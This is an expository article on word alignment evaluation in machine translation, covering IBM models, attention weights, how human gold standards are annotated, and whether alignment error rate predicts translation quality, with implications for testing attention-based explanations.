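# What word alignment evaluation teaches about testing attention-based explanations

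## Word alignment, attention and two ways to judge an explanation

Word alignment is the task of finding which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. Machine translation researchers took it up around 1990 as a step towards building translation systems. Neural translation models use a mechanism called attention, which gives every source word a weight each time the model produces a word of the translation. Many people interpret these weights as an explanation of the output, taking a heavily weighted source word to be the reason the model produced a particular word. From about 2015, researchers tested this interpretation by comparing the weights with word alignments made by people. What this comparison can show depends on what the weights do inside the model and on how we judge an explanation.

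### Links between words

Och and Ney (2003), in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, define an alignment as a set of pairs of word positions. If the source sentence has $J$ words and the target sentence (the translation) has $I$, an alignment is any set

$$A \subseteq \{(j,i) : j = 1,\dots,J;\; i = 1,\dots,I\}$$

in which the pair $(j,i)$ links source word $j$ to target word $i$.

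The German sentence *Gestern hat sie das Buch gekauft* can be translated as *Yesterday she bought the book*. One reasonable alignment is {(1,1), (3,2), (4,4), (5,5), (6,3)}. The link (6,3) joins *gekauft*, at the end of the German sentence, to *bought*, in the middle of the English one, so it crosses the links for *das* and *Buch*. The auxiliary *hat*, word 2, has no link because the English translation uses a single past-tense verb.

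Another annotator might link *hat* to *bought* as well, since the two German words express the past tense together. Nothing in the definition settles this. Och and Ney warn that correspondence between words is a subjective notion, and they pick out idioms, free translations and missing function words as the hard cases. (Some human reference alignments allow for the doubt by marking links as either sure or merely possible.)

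### Learning links from sentence pairs

Statistical machine translation, the main approach before neural networks, searches for the most probable target sentence. In 1993 Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, wrote the task of translating a source sentence $f$ as

$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_{e} \Pr(e)\,\Pr(f \mid e)$$

where $\Pr(e)$ is the probability of $e$ as a sentence of the target language and $\Pr(f \mid e)$ rates how well it accounts for the source. The second factor is the troublesome one. In principle it is an enormous table with an entry for every pair of passages, and nobody can fill such a table by counting. Words recur far more often than sentences do, though, so anyone who knew which words went together could count those and build up the probability of a sentence from its parts. Later systems worked phrase by phrase and needed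 alignments just as much. Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, describes the routine: align a large corpus, collect the target phrases that each source phrase maps to, and turn the counts into a table of translation probabilities.

The corpora held sentence pairs, such as the French and English proceedings of the Canadian parliament, but no word links. Brown and colleagues, who worked at IBM, treated the alignment as a hidden variable and summed over all its possible values. In the simplest of their five models, IBM Model 1,

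$$\Pr(f \mid e) = \frac{\epsilon}{(I+1)^{J}} \sum_{a} \prod_{j=1}^{J} t(f_j \mid e_{a_j})$$

Here $a_j$ is the position of the one target word that source word $j$ links to (0 if there is none), $t(f_j \mid e_{a_j})$ is a word translation probability, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that stands for the choice of sentence length. The model gives all alignments the same prior probability. Training is an instance of the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It starts from equal values of $t$ and repeats two steps. First, the algorithm splits one count for each source word among the target words of its sentence pair, in proportion to the current values of $t$. Then it adds up these fractions over the whole corpus and rescales them into new values of $t$. In the first round, *yesterday* gets as large a share of the count for *Buch* as *book* does. But *book* appears in nearly every sentence pair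 that contains *Buch*, and *yesterday* doesn't, so the share of *book* grows. The word *the* is usually there too, but its probability is spread over all the other German words it occurs with. The example sentence has 46,656 possible alignments under this model, but rearranging the sum avoids having to list them.

Model 2 adds a preference for certain positions. Models 3 to 5 add fertility, the number of words that one word links to, which helps with cases like *übermorgen*, "the day after tomorrow". *HMM-Based Word Alignment in Statistical Translation* (Vogel, Ney and Tillmann, 1996) instead uses a hidden Markov model, in which the probability of each link depends on how far it jumps from the previous one, because neighbouring words tend to stay close together in translation.

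Two programs made these models easy to use, and research on attention repeatedly uses both as baselines. GIZA++ implements the IBM models and the hidden Markov model, and according to Li it remained the state of the art well into the 2010s. Dyer, Chahuneau and Smith (2013) presented the other program, fast_align, in *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Reparameterization of IBM Model 2*. A single parameter controls how strongly fast_align favors links between words at the same relative position in their sentences. On a French-English corpus of 117 million tokens, it trained in 1.7 hours of processor time, compared with 17.2 hours for Model 4 in GIZA++.

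GIZA++ and fast_align learn from sentence pairs alone, and their output is a statistical estimate. On a standard German-English test set, Li lists error rates against human links of 18.7% for GIZA++ and 27.0% for fast_align. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compares attention with fast_align's output, so some of the disagreement may come from fast_align's errors.

### Attention as a learned alignment

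Neural machine translation put a single network in place of the tables, and explicit word links dropped out. In the early models an encoder compressed the source sentence into one vector of fixed length, from which a decoder produced the translation word by word. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single vector was a bottleneck for long sentences. Their encoder keeps a vector $h_j$ for every source word, and the decoder mixes these vectors afresh for each target word $i$:

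$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The decoder's state just before word $i$ is $s_{i-1}$, and $a$ is a small neural network trained jointly with the rest of the model. The change raised BLEU, a score based on word sequences shared with reference translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 in English-French translation with training sentences of up to 50 words.

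Bahdanau and colleagues called $a$ an "alignment model" and suggested reading $\alpha_{ij}$ as the probability that target word $i$ is aligned to, or translated from, source word $j$. By Li's count, the paper uses "alignment" more than twenty times and "attention" three times. Yet the model had no alignment links to learn from, not even hidden ones like those in the IBM models. It learned weights that helped it predict the next word.

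The paper also showed the weights for four sentences as grids, with source words along one side, target words along the other, and brighter cells for larger weights. Most of the bright cells lay along the diagonal. They ran in the opposite direction where *European Economic Area* became *zone économique européenne*, matching the reversed word order in French. Any reader who knew some French could see that the pattern made sense.

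The attention matrix also looked just like the alignment grids of statistical translation, where it was sound to read links as explanations. *An Operation Sequence Model for Explainable Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes the older systems as transparent because an alignment identifies the source word that caused a target word, and calls it tempting to read attention the same way. The causal reading holds by construction in Model 1, where the probability of a target word depends only on the source word it links to. Attention doesn't guarantee this, because the decoder receives a mixture of all the source vectors, each of which already contains information about the whole sentence.

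One of the four original grids shows how attention and word alignment can differ. The model translated *the man* as *l'homme*. An annotator links *the* to *l'* and *man* to *homme*. But choosing between *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'* requires knowing the noun, and for *l'* the model put weight on *man* as well as on *the*. Bahdanau and colleagues present this as a strength, which implies that good attention should sometimes differ from word links.

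### Cross-attention step by step

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built a translation model, the Transformer, almost entirely out of attention. Its cross-attention, the part that connects decoder to encoder, does the same job as the mechanism above in a more elaborate form. Suppose the decoder has produced *Yesterday she* and must predict the next word. It holds a vector $s_i$ that represents this target prefix, while the encoder supplies a vector $h_j$ for each German word. Learned matrices turn the first into a query and each of the others into a key and a value:

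$$q_i = s_i W^Q, \qquad k_j = h_j W^K, \qquad v_j = h_j W^V$$

The dot product of query and key scores how well they match. A softmax then makes the scores positive and scales them to sum to 1, and the results serve as weights in a sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{k'} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{k'} / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, keeps the scores in a range where the softmax can still learn. Several heads carry out this computation in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layer joins their outputs end to end and multiplies them by a further matrix $W^O$ to give one vector, $\mathrm{attn}_i$. Finally a residual connection adds this vector to the one the layer started from, and the layer normalises the sum:

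$$s_i' = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(s_i + \mathrm{attn}_i)$$

The next layer repeats the process with its own heads.

A heat map shows only $\alpha_{ij}$, which is a small part of this. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out that the output also depends on the value vectors. If one source word has weight 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, and another has weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 5, the second contributes more than five times as much, although the map shows the first as dominant. The standard model of Vaswani and colleagues also has six decoder layers with eight heads each, so it has 48 sets of weights for every word it produces. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, notes that it is no longer obvious how to derive one matrix from them.

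The residual connection merges information from the source with information from the target prefix, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) stress in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*. The attention weights sum to 1 however much the source contributes, so they can't show the balance between the two. The model also computes these weights before it chooses a word. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) objects that they are therefore the same for every candidate word at that position, whereas an alignment should change with the word.

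### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers had often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have one without the other. For example, a model might have a second component, trained on justifications that people wrote, that composes a justification for each decision. These justifications may read very well, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model made the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it.

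Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not rely on people's opinion of the explanation, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need one. It also should not rely on human-provided right answers, because those reflect beliefs about what the model ought to do, and an explanation has to cover mistakes as well as successes. If a model mistranslates *gekauft* ("bought") as *sold*, the explanation should show where *sold* came from, but the human alignment of the correct translation doesn't contain that word. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to attention, even though it is part of the model. The claim that attention explains the output needs testing like any other, and the wider dispute over that claim centers on experiments that alter the weights or the input.

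A thesis of November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still uses this distinction and adds that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, whose results vary across tasks and models. *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) still follows the older practice, evaluating the explainability of translation models partly by how well their attention agrees with statistical alignments.

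Agreement with human links directly measures plausibility, which is how well the words an explanation highlights match those a competent bilingual would choose. It measures faithfulness only if the model, for each word it produces, relies on the source words that annotators linked to that word. If it does, the human links describe the model's computation, and distance from them measures unfaithfulness.

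If it's false, the score can mislead in both directions. Suppose someone runs GIZA++ on a model's translations and offers the links as an explanation of the model. The links would agree well with human links, but they would be identical for a second model that produced the same translations in a different way, because GIZA++ uses only the sentences. A faithful account of how a model chose *l'* would have to include *man*, which would lower its score.

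For some words the premise is very credible. Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained a German-English Transformer and measured how much the probability of each output word varied when they added noise to the source words, and then to the target prefix. In a sentence thanking a Mr Burtone, the first fragment of the name depended almost entirely on the source, as one would expect for an unfamiliar name. But *gentlemen*, in the phrase *ladies and gentlemen*, depended heavily on the prefix, particularly on *ladies*. An annotator would still link *gentlemen* to *Kollegen*, because an alignment can't record that a word came from the target side. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) attributes other departures from alignment to source words that aren't linked to the output word but influence its translation, as *man* does for *l'*. The premise can hold for one word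 and fail for another a few positions away, and an error rate averaged over a test set doesn't distinguish these cases.

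## How human gold standards for word alignment are made

A gold standard for word alignment is a set of sentence pairs in which people have linked the corresponding words by hand. Melamed's *Manual Annotation of Translational Equivalence* (1998) describes an early one, from a project called Blinker, for "bilingual linker". Seven annotators worked through 250 pairs of Bible verses in modern English and French. Annotators saw both verses on a screen and drew lines between corresponding words, or from a word to a bar marked "Not Translated". They could not move on until every word had a line. Melamed wanted this rule partly because he was amazed at how many words he had skipped when he tried the task himself.

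The annotators saw only the two texts. No translation model was used, so the links record how particular readers, following particular conventions, matched the words.

### Why there is no single right answer

In one verse, Noah begins *to be an husbandman* in the English and *cultiver la terre*, "to till the land", in the French. The phrases mean the same thing here but don't match word by word. An annotator could link only *husbandman* to *cultiver* and leave the other words unlinked, or link every word of one phrase to every word of the other, which produces twelve links for a single correspondence.

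Function words cause a different problem. Graça, Pardal and colleagues (2008), in *Building a golden collection of parallel Multi-Language Word Alignments*, discuss the English *i did receive the request* and the Portuguese *recebi de facto o pedido*. *De facto* means "indeed", and no English word here has that meaning, although *did* would serve the same purpose if the speaker used it for emphasis. Graça and colleagues left *de facto* unlinked and admit that the choice is arguable.

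When a translation is free, annotators have to decide how much shared meaning justifies a link. In another of Melamed's verses, the English has people bring "their quotas of barley and straw" to the proper place. In the French, they bring the barley and straw to where the king was, each according to his orders. *Quotas* and *orders* share some meaning, but not much.

A word translated by several words is easier to align, because the annotator can link it to each of them. For example, the German *Zahnarzttermin* links to both words of *dentist's appointment*. Alignment is harder when the several words contribute unequally, as *hat* and *gekauft* do to *bought* in the German sentence about the book.

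### One kind of link or two

Melamed allowed only one kind of link and set a convention for each hard case. After a trial round, he sorted the annotators' differences into types, and the annotators discussed and voted on each type. The *Annotation Style Guide for the Blinker Project* records the resulting conventions. Annotators link idioms and loose paraphrases as wholes, connecting every word in one phrase to every word in the other. They link both halves of a French negation such as *ne ... pas* to the English negation. If only one language has a determiner, they link it to the translation of its noun. They link an auxiliary verb without a counterpart to the translation of its main verb, so in the German *hat gekauft*, the link from *hat* to *bought* counts as much as the link from *gekauft*. Annotators may mark a word "Not Translated" only if deleting it would bring the two verses closer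 in meaning.

A different vote could have produced different rules. Melamed told the annotators that he cared more about consistency than correctness, which he said was often quite subjective for this task. He also offered bonuses of up to $200 to the annotators whose links agreed best with everyone else's.

Och and Ney instead let annotators express doubt. Their scheme, which first appeared in *A Comparison of Alignment Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (2000), has sure links for clear cases and possible links for ambiguous ones. Every sure link also counts as possible. Two annotators each produce a set of sure links and a set of possible links, look at where they differ, and improve their work if they can. The final reference is then

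$$S = S_1 \cap S_2, \qquad P = P_1 \cup P_2$$

A link goes into the sure set $S$ only if both annotators called it sure, and into the possible set $P$ if either of them drew it at all. Suppose one annotator is certain that *hat* belongs with *bought* and the other is certain that it doesn't. The link then goes into $P$ but not $S$, and the finished reference doesn't show whether the annotators disagreed about it or both found it ambiguous.

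The merging rule also makes the reference lenient. Alignment error rate (AER), the standard score for disagreement with a gold standard, runs from 0 (best) to 1. It penalises an aligner for missing a sure link and for proposing a link that isn't marked as possible. Each annotator's own sure links contain all of $S$ and lie within $P$, so both annotators score 0, however much their sure links differ.

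Later projects kept the two labels but changed what they meant. TALP, a language technology centre in Barcelona, had three annotators link 500 English-Spanish sentence pairs from the European Parliament. It treated the differences that remained after discussion as equally valid options and merged them by a vote, in which a sure link counts 1, a possible link 0 and no link −1. A link becomes sure if its total is more than half the number of annotators, so two votes for sure and one for possible are enough. A strict intersection would have made that link possible. For Graça and colleagues, a sure link joins words that translate each other in any context, and a possible link joins words that do so only in some contexts, or function words that one language may omit. When their annotators disagreed, they had to reach a decision and write it into the guidelines. Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2025),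 in *MockConf*, a dataset of interpreted speeches, similarly label a link possible rather than sure if one needs the context or a grammatical dependency to understand it.

### How far annotators agree

To compare two annotators with link sets $X$ and $Y$, Melamed used

$$D(X,Y) = \frac{2\,|X \cap Y|}{|X| + |Y|}$$

and weighted the links so that a word with many of them didn't dominate. If each annotator draws three links and they share two, the agreement is 67%. On the Bible verses it averaged about 82%, and the averages for individual pairs of annotators ranged from 74% to 90%. When Melamed removed every link that touched a function word, the average rose to about 92%. So an aligner that reaches 82% against one of these annotators, by the same measure, does about as well as another annotator would, and much of the remaining difference concerns words like *of* and *the*.

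Melamed blamed the imperfect agreement partly on verses that differed in meaning and partly on cases that the guide didn't cover. The software also contributed, because the lines ran together when one verse was much longer than the other. One annotator admitted to giving up when this happened and probably leaving some words unlinked.

Graça and colleagues measured agreement twice, on six language pairs. In the first round it averaged 84.0%. They found that most of the errors came from different readings of the guidelines, for instance on compound nouns, so they revised the guidelines. The second round used new sentences that were longer and harder, yet agreement rose to 91.6%. (If the annotators also have to agree on sure versus possible, the figures are 71.7% and 84.2%.) Agreement presumably rose because the rules were clearer, not because the annotators knew the languages better. A high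 agreement rate can therefore show that people have learned the same conventions without showing that those conventions suit another purpose, such as explaining a model.

Looser translation makes the task harder. Javorský and colleagues hired professional translators to annotate transcripts of student interpreters. The translators first linked stretches of speech, then the words inside each linked pair. Two of them annotated the same recording. Their agreement on where the stretches begin and end had a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Only 24% to 30% of their links between stretches were identical, depending on whose annotation served as the reference. This is only one recording, and an exact match is a strict criterion, but disagreements about stretches carry over to the words because annotators could not link words across different pairs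 of stretches.

### The test sets

Researchers have used three gold standards for decades. Och and Ney made the first, a French-English set, from the Hansards, the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. Researchers credit the second, a German-English set from RWTH Aachen University, to *AER* (Vilar, Popović and Ney, 2006). Mihalcea and Pedersen prepared the third, a Romanian-English set, for a competition between aligners described in *An Evaluation Exercise for Word Alignment* (2003). *OmniAlign* (2026), a paper on a new aligner, still evaluates on all three language pairs with data from these sources.

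| Test set | Sentence pairs | Links | Sure links | Links per pair | Sure links per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-English (Hansards) | 484 | 19,222 | 4,376 (23%) | 40 | 9 |
| German-English (RWTH) | 508 | 10,534 | about 9,590 (91%) | 21 | 19 |
| Romanian-English, first 148 of 248 test pairs | 148 | 3,181 | 3,181 (100%) | 21 | 21 |

The French and Romanian counts come from Fraser and Marcu (2007), *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation*, and the German counts come from *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*. Each total includes the sure links.

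The French set differs from the others. Its English sentences average about 16 words but have only nine sure links, so at least seven words in a typical sentence have no link that an aligner must find. The aligner may also choose freely among about thirty optional links. The Romanian set has no optional links. Its two annotators had to link every word or mark it as having no counterpart, and a third settled their disagreements.

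Most of the difference probably comes from the annotation scheme, not from French and English being harder to match up. Graça and colleagues also annotated English-French parliamentary text, and 72% of their links are sure. They put the Hansards figure at 28.6%, a little above the 23% that follows from Fraser and Marcu's counts, and suggest that it is lower than theirs because disagreements were merged into possible links. When Fraser and Marcu re-annotated 110 Hansards sentence pairs under the Blinker rules, which make every link sure, they produced about 21 sure links per pair.

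The languages also have some influence. In the collection of Graça and colleagues, which uses the same sentences and guidelines for every language pair, the share of links marked sure ranges from 56% for English-Portuguese to 79% for Spanish-French. But differences between annotators may explain part of this range. One annotator worked on all three pairs that include French, which have the three highest shares, and another worked on all three that don't.

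The scheme affects how good an aligner looks. In the 2003 competition, the best error rate was 5.71% on French and 28.86% on Romanian. Mihalcea and Pedersen attributed the difference to training data, since the French corpus had 20 million words and the Romanian one about a million. They also scored the systems against sure links alone, using the F-measure, which has the same form as $D$ with the reference as one of the two sets. The best results were 80.54% for French and 71.14% for Romanian, so the gap shrinks from 23 points to 9 when the optional French links no longer help. This comparison is rough because the best system may not be the same one each time. Training data may well account for the remaining gap.

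*Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) reports a similar gap for one aligner, which has an error rate of 4.0% on English-French and 22.0% on English-Romanian. The aligner's links are acceptable 97% of the time in French and 92% in Romanian, but it finds 95% of the sure links in French and only 68% in Romanian. This is roughly what we would expect if the Romanian reference marks as sure many links of a kind that the French one marks as only acceptable.

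### What the links leave out

The two Bible texts in Blinker both go back to older texts and are not translations of each other. Melamed therefore told annotators to ask whether two passages could both have arisen from a third, rather than whether one could have arisen as a translation of the other. A Blinker link does not mean that the French word gave rise to the English one. Och and Ney likewise note that their reference favours neither direction of translation. A translation model, however, computes each target word from the source and the target prefix. Anyone who scores attention against these links is treating links between words that share a meaning as evidence of which source words caused the output.

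A link also can't record that a target word depends on earlier target words, as *gentlemen* did on *ladies*, and some conventions replace this dependence with a link to the source. If a pronoun in one verse refers to an earlier noun, and the verse in the other language has no corresponding pronoun, Blinker annotators link the pronoun to the translation of that noun. A model that produced the pronoun may have relied mainly on the noun it had just written, but the gold standard links the pronoun only to the source word.

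Some target words have no source counterpart. Graça and colleagues leave mistranslations unlinked, so *semestre* has no link to *autumn* where *este semestre* ("this semester") appears for the English *this autumn*. Cross-attention weights always sum to 1, so researchers who compare them with human links have to decide what weights an unlinked word should have. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* treats such a word as linked equally to every source word, although no annotator drew those links. This penalises a model for concentrating on one source word.

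Javorský and colleagues add labels for omissions and additions, which partly helps. In one of their examples, a speaker mentioned a camera together with artificial intelligence, and the interpreter later mentioned the camera again where the speaker hadn't. The label marks the camera as an addition but doesn't record that the word came from earlier in the speech.

A missing link may also be an oversight. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) describes this problem in a German-French test set for matching whole sentences. The set marks some sentences as having no counterpart but omits others, so a system may lose points for correctly leaving an omitted sentence unmatched. Melamed's forced choice prevents this for words, although he concedes that difficult forced decisions are unreliable.

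Finally, the annotators linked words in a reference translation, not in the model's own output. To use their links, researchers usually make the model score the reference translation word by word, a procedure called forced decoding. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* does this, giving its two models the preceding words of the reference at every step. When the models translate the same German sentences on their own (free decoding), they reach BLEU scores of 23.85 and 27.18, where 100 would mean wording identical to the reference. The human links therefore often describe words that the model would not have chosen, in a context it would not have produced.

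The same problems arise whenever people's judgements serve as the reference for an explanation, for example when annotators highlight the words that justify a classifier's decision. An error of 15% means little unless researchers also measure how often the annotators disagreed before reconciling their versions. Ambiguous cases need their own label, separate from disagreements, and keeping every annotator's version helps researchers tell the two apart. New gold standards don't always mark ambiguity. In *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography*, Vico and Libovický (2026) linked 145 Italian-Piedmontese sentence pairs themselves and marked no links as merely possible. Researchers who publish a reference should also state which dependencies the annotators couldn't record. For word alignment, these include every influence of the target prefix and the origin of any word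 that appears in the model's translation but not in the one the annotators saw.

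## Alignment error rate and whether it predicts translation quality

To score an aligner against a gold standard, we count how many of its links the annotators also drew and decide how heavily to penalize a wrong link compared with a missing one. Alignment error rate (AER) uses a fixed weighting, and for years researchers assumed that a lower AER meant a more useful alignment. Alignments were mainly used to build statistical translation systems, so researchers could test this assumption by building systems from alignments with different AERs and comparing the translations. Several groups did so from 2006 on. They found that large improvements in AER often brought little or no improvement in translation, and they disagreed about why.

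### What the score counts

Let $A$ be the set of links that an aligner proposes, $S$ the sure links and $P$ the possible links, which include the sure ones. Precision is the share of proposed links that the reference allows, and recall is the share of sure links that the aligner finds:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap P|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap S|}{|S|}$$

AER pools the two counts:

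$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap P| + |A \cap S|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Suppose the annotators of the earlier German sentence, *Gestern hat sie das Buch gekauft*, mark its five links as sure and add a possible link from *hat* to *bought*. An aligner finds the sure links for *Gestern*, *sie*, *das* and *Buch*, finds the possible link for *hat*, and wrongly links *gekauft* to *book*. Five of its six links are acceptable, so its precision is 0.83. It found four of the five sure links, so its recall is 0.80. Its AER is $1 - 9/11$, or 0.18.

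The F-measure, which is older and comes from information retrieval, combines precision and recall with an adjustable weight $\alpha$:

$$F_\alpha = \left(\frac{\alpha}{\text{precision}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{\text{recall}}\right)^{-1}$$

The F-measure weights precision and recall equally at $\alpha = 0.5$ and gives recall more weight at smaller values. For example, an alignment with precision 0.6 and recall 0.8 and one with precision 0.8 and recall 0.6 both score 0.69 at $\alpha = 0.5$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the first scores 0.77 and the second 0.62.

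If every link in the reference is sure, $|A \cap P|$ and $|A \cap S|$ are the same number, and $1 - \text{AER}$ is exactly the balanced F-measure. The inventors of AER accordingly described it as derived from the F-measure. Fraser and Marcu pointed out that this breaks down once some links are merely possible. We can see why by rewriting the formula:

$$1 - \text{AER} = \frac{|A| \cdot \text{precision} + |S| \cdot \text{recall}}{|A| + |S|}$$

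This is an ordinary weighted average, so high precision can make up for low recall. The F-measure is a harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower of the two values.

Fraser and Marcu's counterexample has 100 sure links and two aligners that each propose 100 links. The first aligner proposes 50 acceptable links, all of them sure, so its precision and recall are both 0.50. The second proposes 75 acceptable links, of which only 25 are sure, so its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.25. For each aligner, the number of acceptable links plus the number of sure links is 100, so AER is $1 - 100/200 = 0.5$. The balanced F-measure is 0.50 for the first aligner and 0.375 for the second.

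An aligner can easily raise its precision by proposing only the links it is most confident about. Fraser and Marcu conclude that one can get a good AER by guessing very few links. This works especially well when the reference has few sure links to miss, as in the French-English Hansards set, which has nine per sentence pair. Suppose a cautious aligner proposes eight links, all sure, and leaves half the sentence unlinked. A fuller aligner proposes sixteen links: all nine sure ones, five optional ones and two wrong ones. The cautious aligner has an AER of 5.9% and the fuller one 8.0%. The balanced F-measure also puts the cautious aligner slightly ahead, at 0.94 to 0.93. A different reference can reverse the order. Fraser and Marcu's re-annotation has about 21 links per pair, all of them sure. If those 21 include the fourteen acceptable links the fuller aligner proposed, the cautious aligner's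 AER rises to 45% and the fuller one's to 24%.

### Fraser and Marcu's experiment

The phrase-based translation systems of the time accepted a source phrase and a target phrase as a pair if no link ran from a word inside the pair to a word outside it. A wrong link could therefore block good phrase pairs, and a missing link could let in bad ones.

Fraser and Marcu varied the alignment and kept the sentence pairs and the language models fixed. They degraded alignments by cutting the corpus into halves, quarters, eighths or sixteenths, running GIZA++ on each piece separately and joining the results. They improved alignments by training GIZA++ on two, four or eight times as much text and then discarding the extra text. In each run GIZA++ links a word of one language to at most one word of the other, so researchers usually run it in both directions and combine the outputs. Fraser and Marcu combined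 them by intersection (only links found in both directions), by union (all links found in either) and with a heuristic called "refined". For each alignment they built a translation system, retuned the weights of its components and measured BLEU on held-out text.

They then measured how well each alignment score predicted BLEU across the systems, using $r^2$, the share of the variation in BLEU that a straight-line fit to the alignment score accounts for.

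| Training corpus (English words) | Reference | Score | $r^2$ with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-English, medium (8.4 million) | original | AER | 0.16 |
| | original | balanced F | 0.20 |
| | sure links only | balanced F | 0.67 |
| | original | F, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.80 |
| | sure links only | F, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 0.85 |
| French-English, large (67.4 million) | original | F, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.62 |
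| | sure links only | F, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 0.64 |
| Arabic-English, medium (12.4 million) | sure links only | F, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.93 |
| Arabic-English, large (99.3 million) | sure links only | F, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.90 |
| Romanian-English (1.0 million) | sure links only | F, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.94 |

Fraser and Marcu blame the poor result for AER on its formula and recommend that people stop using it, but their results suggest that the reference annotation is at least as much to blame. Replacing AER with the balanced F-measure on the original French links raised $r^2$ only from 0.16 to 0.20. Re-annotating 110 sentences with only sure links raised it to 0.67. AER and the balanced F-measure are equivalent on such a reference, so AER's $r^2$ is also 0.67. The counterexample is valid, but it probably explains little of the gap. Weighting recall heavily also recovered most of the lost correlation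 without new annotation, presumably because a cautious aligner then gains less from the optional links.

The highest $r^2$ values in the table are probably too high, because Fraser and Marcu tried nine values of $\alpha$, from 0.1 to 0.9, and report $r^2$ for the best one on the same systems they used to choose it. The Romanian result also comes from only fifteen systems, five for each way of combining directions. A fairer test would choose $\alpha$ on some systems and predict the BLEU scores of others. The results on the large corpora come close to such a test, since the best $\alpha$ was again 0.1 for Arabic and 0.4 for the re-annotated French sentences, but the medium corpora are parts of the large ones. For French, $r^2$ fell from 0.85 on the medium corpus to 0.64 on the large one. Fraser and Marcu say they can't fully explain this drop and suspect hidden factors in their translation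 system, which they had used for a long time on Arabic but not on French.

In *All Links are not the Same*, Davis, Xie and Small object that tuning $\alpha$ separately for each setting amounts to using a different metric each time. Their own metric is meant to correct a different fault, which is that AER and the F-measure count links, so a word with many links influences the score more than a word with one. In their metric, each word contributes half a unit, shared equally among its links. A one-to-one link therefore weighs 1, and when two words both link to the same three words, each of the six links weighs 5/12. In a similar experiment with 30 French-English systems, this metric reached an $r^2$ of 0.88 without tuning, against 0.72 for AER.

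Oddly, AER did much better here than the 0.16 that Fraser and Marcu found, even though both used human links from the same Hansards set. Davis and colleagues found a possible reason in how they had recorded words without a counterpart. Some of their alignments explicitly linked these words to an empty word, and others left them unlinked. When they deleted all the empty links, $r^2$ for AER rose to 0.87, almost matching their own metric before the deletion. When they added an empty link for every unlinked word, it fell to 0.08. The translation system ignores empty links, so these edits changed how well AER seemed to predict translation quality without changing any of the translations.

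### Large gains in alignment, small gains in translation

*Word-Based Alignment, Phrase-Based Translation* (Lopez and Resnik, 2006) collected results from papers that reported both AER and BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues lowered AER from 16.6% to 13.6% on the French-English Hansards and gained 0.2 BLEU. On German-English dialogues, they lowered it from 12.2% to 7.5% and gained 1.2. Ittycheriah and Roukos lowered AER on Arabic-English from 23.7% to 12.2% and gained 0.9, 1.4 and 2.0 BLEU on three test sets. A gain of two points is worthwhile, but it required removing about half of all alignment errors. Lopez and Resnik warn that the error rates are not strictly comparable because the reference alignments follow different schemes.

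They saw three possible explanations. Better links might help one part of the translation system and harm another, the metrics might be poor, or phrase-based translation might not depend much on alignment quality. So that the choice of alignment metric wouldn't matter, they built Chinese-English systems from alignments that got worse by every measure at once. They made the alignments worse by cutting a corpus of a million sentence pairs into 10, 100 or 1,000 pieces and aligning each piece separately. They combined the two alignment directions the same way throughout.

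Between the best and the worst alignment, precision fell from 0.71 to 0.54 and recall from 0.86 to 0.72, while AER rose from 22.6% to 38.6% and BLEU fell from 28.0 to 25.9. Going from the best alignment to the next best raised AER by 5 points and lowered BLEU by 0.3. Precision and recall fell together, so reweighting them would not change this pattern, and a flawed formula can't be the whole reason why gains in AER improved translation so little.

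Lopez and Resnik also looked for the stage at which the damage from bad alignments disappeared. For each test sentence, they took the system's thousand best candidate translations and used the reference translations to select the ones that gave the highest BLEU. Even with the worst alignment, this selection scored 37.4, far above the 28.0 that the system with the best alignment scored without it, so the system still had the phrases needed for a good translation. They think the size of the corpus is partly responsible, since even a bad aligner gets some occurrences of a phrase right. When they added a component that uses word probabilities from IBM Model 1 but no alignment links, the difference between the best and worst alignments shrank from 2.1 to 1.2 points, mainly because the systems with poor alignments improved.

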